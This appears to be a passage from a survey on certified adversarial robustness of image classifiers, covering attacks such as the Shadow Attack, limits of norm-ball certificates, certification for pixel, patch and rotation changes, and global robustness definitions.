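An attacker may not need to change an image, since networks misclassify some unaltered ones. Certified training can make these errors more common. De Palma's CC-Dist network for a radius of 8/255 misclassifies 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 22% for its adversarially trained teacher. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that raises error on unaltered inputs should count as making a system less secure.

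Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with this part. He thinks the right trade-off depends on how often an attacker is present. The choice between CC-Dist and its teacher also depends on what evidence of robustness a user accepts. If only proved accuracy under attack counts (35.05% for CC-Dist and none for the teacher), CC-Dist is the better choice once attackers supply more than about 40% of the images. The teacher is always better for a user who trusts AutoAttack's results, since it is then more accurate both with and without an attack.

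### Certificates for misclassified images

An attacker who changes an image by more than its certified radius can even get a certificate for the altered image. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) designed the Shadow Attack for this purpose in *Breaking certified defenses*. It makes large but smooth changes, mostly to brightness, by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and shifts in colour. Against randomised smoothing, it pushes 400 noisy copies of the image towards the same wrong class, because agreement among noisy copies produces a large certified radius.

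The less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier returned a prediction. On CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the originals. On ImageNet, with the same noise, the altered images had a smaller average radius than the originals (0.38 compared with 0.61), so wrong predictions do not always get larger radii.

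The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP and certified for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. About 33% of the altered images received both a wrong label and a certificate, while only 28% to 29% of the unaltered images received both the right label and a certificate.

Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't invalidate the certificates, which can all be correct even when the labels are wrong. Suppose the original image is at 0 on a line, the predicted class changes at 1, and the attacker moves the image to 3. Every point less than 2 away from the altered image has the same wrong class, so a certificate for that radius is correct, and the original lies outside it. The attack shows that a system shouldn't treat a certificate as evidence that the label is right.

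### The case for norm balls as a minimum

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) argues that robustness within a norm ball is a minimal requirement. If changes too small to see can alter a network's predictions, the network is unsafe for security-critical use, even if it handles rotations or stickers well. An attacker who is free to make large changes can usually make small ones too.

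A proof needs an exact definition of the allowed changes, and nobody can write one for "looks the same to a person". A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) supports this point with a theorem that a distance that always agreed with human labels would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, one could classify any image by finding its nearest labelled example.

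This is a good reason to want small-perturbation robustness, but not a reason to treat it as sufficient. The two sides also disagree about whether it helps against other changes. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that it can, while Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions to the norm-ball problem do not seem to carry over to other threat models.

### Certificates for other kinds of change

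Bound propagation can also handle perturbation sets other than norm balls, if the verifier can minimize a linear function over the set. This is easy when an attacker may change at most k pixels, each to any value. The verifier computes the largest drop each pixel can cause on its own and adds up the k largest drops. But the resulting bounds are loose, because the range of each hidden unit has to cover every possible choice of pixels.

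*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bounds by splitting the problem according to which pixels change. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from an MNIST image, too many to check separately. The method therefore tries to prove robustness for large groups of choices at once, such as all those that include at least two pixels from a given set. It splits a group only if the proof fails, and calls an exact solver if it gets down to a single choice of pixels.

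Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks and left out images with a known successful attack. FocusBranch proved robustness in 2,799 of the remaining 3,189 cases, including nearly all of those for three or four pixels, 87% for five and 57% for six. For one convolutional MNIST network at five pixels, 67 of 100 images remained and FocusBranch proved all of them robust, so exactly 67% of the 100 images were both correctly classified and robust. Almost all the evidence comes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they tried only ten images at three pixels, and FocusBranch proved four of the five that remained.

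A patch, such as a sticker, is a block of neighbouring pixels that can take any values. A 5-by-5 patch fits on an MNIST image in only 576 positions. For each position, the possible images form a box in which the patch's 25 pixels vary and the rest stay fixed. Ordinary bound propagation can handle such a box. Certifying all 576 boxes would certify the image against the patch, but with 25 pixels unrestricted, the bounds may be too loose to certify every box.

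For rotations, Mangal and colleagues describe methods that bound the parameters of the rotation instead of the pixels. A rotation of up to ten degrees then has one unknown, the angle, even though it may change many pixels a lot. Shifts by whole pixels can be checked one by one, without a relaxation. There are 49 shifts of up to three pixels horizontally and vertically, including no shift, and running the network on all 49 shows whether any of them changes the prediction. Certifying a small ball around each shifted image would also cover shifts combined with small pixel changes.

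Each certificate covers only its own set of perturbations. For instance, shifting the handwritten 1 by one pixel changes 40 pixels, far more than the six that FocusBranch could sometimes handle.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

Certification shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes in its definition. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) build a broader criticism on this distinction in *Position*. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted class. Researchers often call that image the nearest adversarial example, but if the original image is itself adversarial, the network may classify the nearest one correctly.

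A classifier that predicts the same class for every input, with a constant expected score of 0.75, has every prediction certified at every radius, even though it is usually wrong. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it would be right 10% of the time, so its certified accuracy would be 10% at every radius.

A constant classifier, which assigns every input to the same class, would have a larger average radius than any useful network, so an average radius means little without the network's accuracy. This is not a problem for evaluations that have known labels and report certified accuracy, because certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the usual description of a certificate holds in academic tests that assume the true class is known.

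The criticism has more force in deployment, where images arrive without labels. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report that randomised smoothing on ImageNet certified 70.06% of predictions at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, but only 56.08% of all predictions were both certified and correct. About one in five certified predictions was therefore wrong, even without an attack.

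Cullen and colleagues also argue that the existence of a certificate doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the image. The best reply is a theorem from Mangal and colleagues about systems that certify each image on arrival and decline to answer if the check fails. If an attacker changes an image by at most ε and the altered image passes the check at radius ε, the original is inside the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same class. Passing the check doesn't rule out an attack, but it guarantees that any attack within ε didn't change the answer. The theorem doesn't cover the Shadow Attack, which changes images by more than ε.

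Two of the paper's other warnings also concern deployment. One is that an attacker can use certificates to learn where not to search, so only people with trusted access to the model should see them. This makes little difference in a white-box evaluation, because an attacker who has the weights can compute the certificates anyway. The other is that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can still improve security, but think a false sense of security is likely. They argue this by analogy with privacy guarantees, which they think could become mere advertising, and give no evidence about how people use certificates.

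Even when the labels of the test images are known, the evaluator still assumes that the true label is the same throughout the ball. Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption on an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They made 100 altered images automatically, by moving each digit towards a similar image of another class, and one of the researchers edited 50 more by hand. All the changes stayed within the radius. Forty people then labelled the digits.

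For 88% of the hand-edited images, at least 70% of the people who labelled them agreed on a new digit. The network's certificates were valid, but at this radius they guaranteed the original label even when an edit had changed the digit. The network therefore mostly kept the original label and agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the hand-edited images, compared with 63% of the automatically edited ones.

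The remedy is a smaller radius. CNN-Cert's ℓ∞ radii on MNIST are mostly below 0.05, and changes that small can rarely turn one digit into another. But adversarial training can cause a milder form of the problem even at small radii. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more likely than an undefended network to keep the original label when an image had been changed enough that people saw a different digit.

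### From tested images to new ones

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) objects that researchers can certify only the images in their test set, so it is unclear what the certificates show about new data. A certificate for one image guarantees nothing about other images, but certified accuracy on a random sample provides an estimate of certified accuracy for the population it came from.

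Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality for this step. For n randomly chosen test images, it implies with 95% confidence that

certified accuracy in the population ≥ certified accuracy in the sample − √(ln 20 / 2n).

The allowance for sampling error is 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 images, so CC-Dist's certified accuracy of 35.05% at 8/255 becomes at least 33.8%. Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on 200 images, for which the allowance is 8.7 points, and this lowers its certified accuracy from 79.5% to 70.8%. Most of CNN-Cert's averages are over ten images, for which the allowance would be 39 points.

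Mangal and colleagues also prove that certified accuracy in the population is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the radius. With 95% confidence, CC-Dist would therefore classify at least 33.8% of new images correctly under any attack that changes them by up to 8/255. Empirical robust accuracy can't support this kind of guarantee, however large the test set. The proof assumes that true labels don't change within the radius, but the hand-edited digits show that they can for MNIST at a radius of 0.4.

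The inference also requires that the new images come from the same source as the test images, and that nobody used the test set to choose the network. The first condition is hard to check. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the relevant set of balls has no formal definition, so researchers use the balls around test images. An attacker who can choose the starting image also breaks this first condition, by picking one that the network misclassifies or cannot certify.

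Certifying each image as it arrives avoids the need to generalise from a sample, but it has to be fast, and Lipschitz bounds are fast enough. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier programs for this kind of check could give false certificates that an attacker could exploit. They then wrote a formally verified program.

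Randomised smoothing is much slower, and Zargarbashi and colleagues speed it up by weakening the guarantee. They replace most of the calculation with a quick test calibrated on a sample of unlabelled images. In their ImageNet experiment, certification took one run of the network per image instead of 1,950. The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of all future inputs will pass the test even though an attacker has changed their predicted class. This limit is an average, so it need not hold for any particular image or class, and the inputs that wrongly pass could all belong to one class.

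### What global robustness would require

Global robustness is a property of the whole network rather than of one image. No useful classifier can satisfy the obvious definition, that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class, because some such pairs always lie on opposite sides of the boundary between two classes. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example of a classifier that is robust at every training point for any radius below 0.0054, but has another point at which it is not robust for any radius, however small.

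*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* lets the classifier abstain and requires only that, when it answers two inputs within ε of each other, it gives them the same class. A system that abstains whenever it cannot certify an input at radius ε meets this definition, because if it answers both inputs, the first one's certificate covers the second. But a system that always abstains also meets it, so one still needs a representative test set to measure how often a globally robust network answers and how often it is right.

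A network with no built-in check needs a different definition of global robustness. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) requires two nearby inputs to get the same class only if the network is confident about both. Proving this is much harder than certifying one image, because both inputs can vary over the whole input space. The paper's verifier, TwoSafe, bounds the difference between the two inputs' activations at each layer. This gives tighter bounds than bounding each input's activations separately and subtracting.

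Earlier verifiers for this property handled only up to about 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handles networks with 500 ReLUs in a layer, or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even small image classifiers exceed the sizes that Athavale and colleagues report.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than an absolute one. It describes the expected inputs with a program that generates them at random, then estimates how robust the network is across that distribution. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the program represents the images the network will receive.
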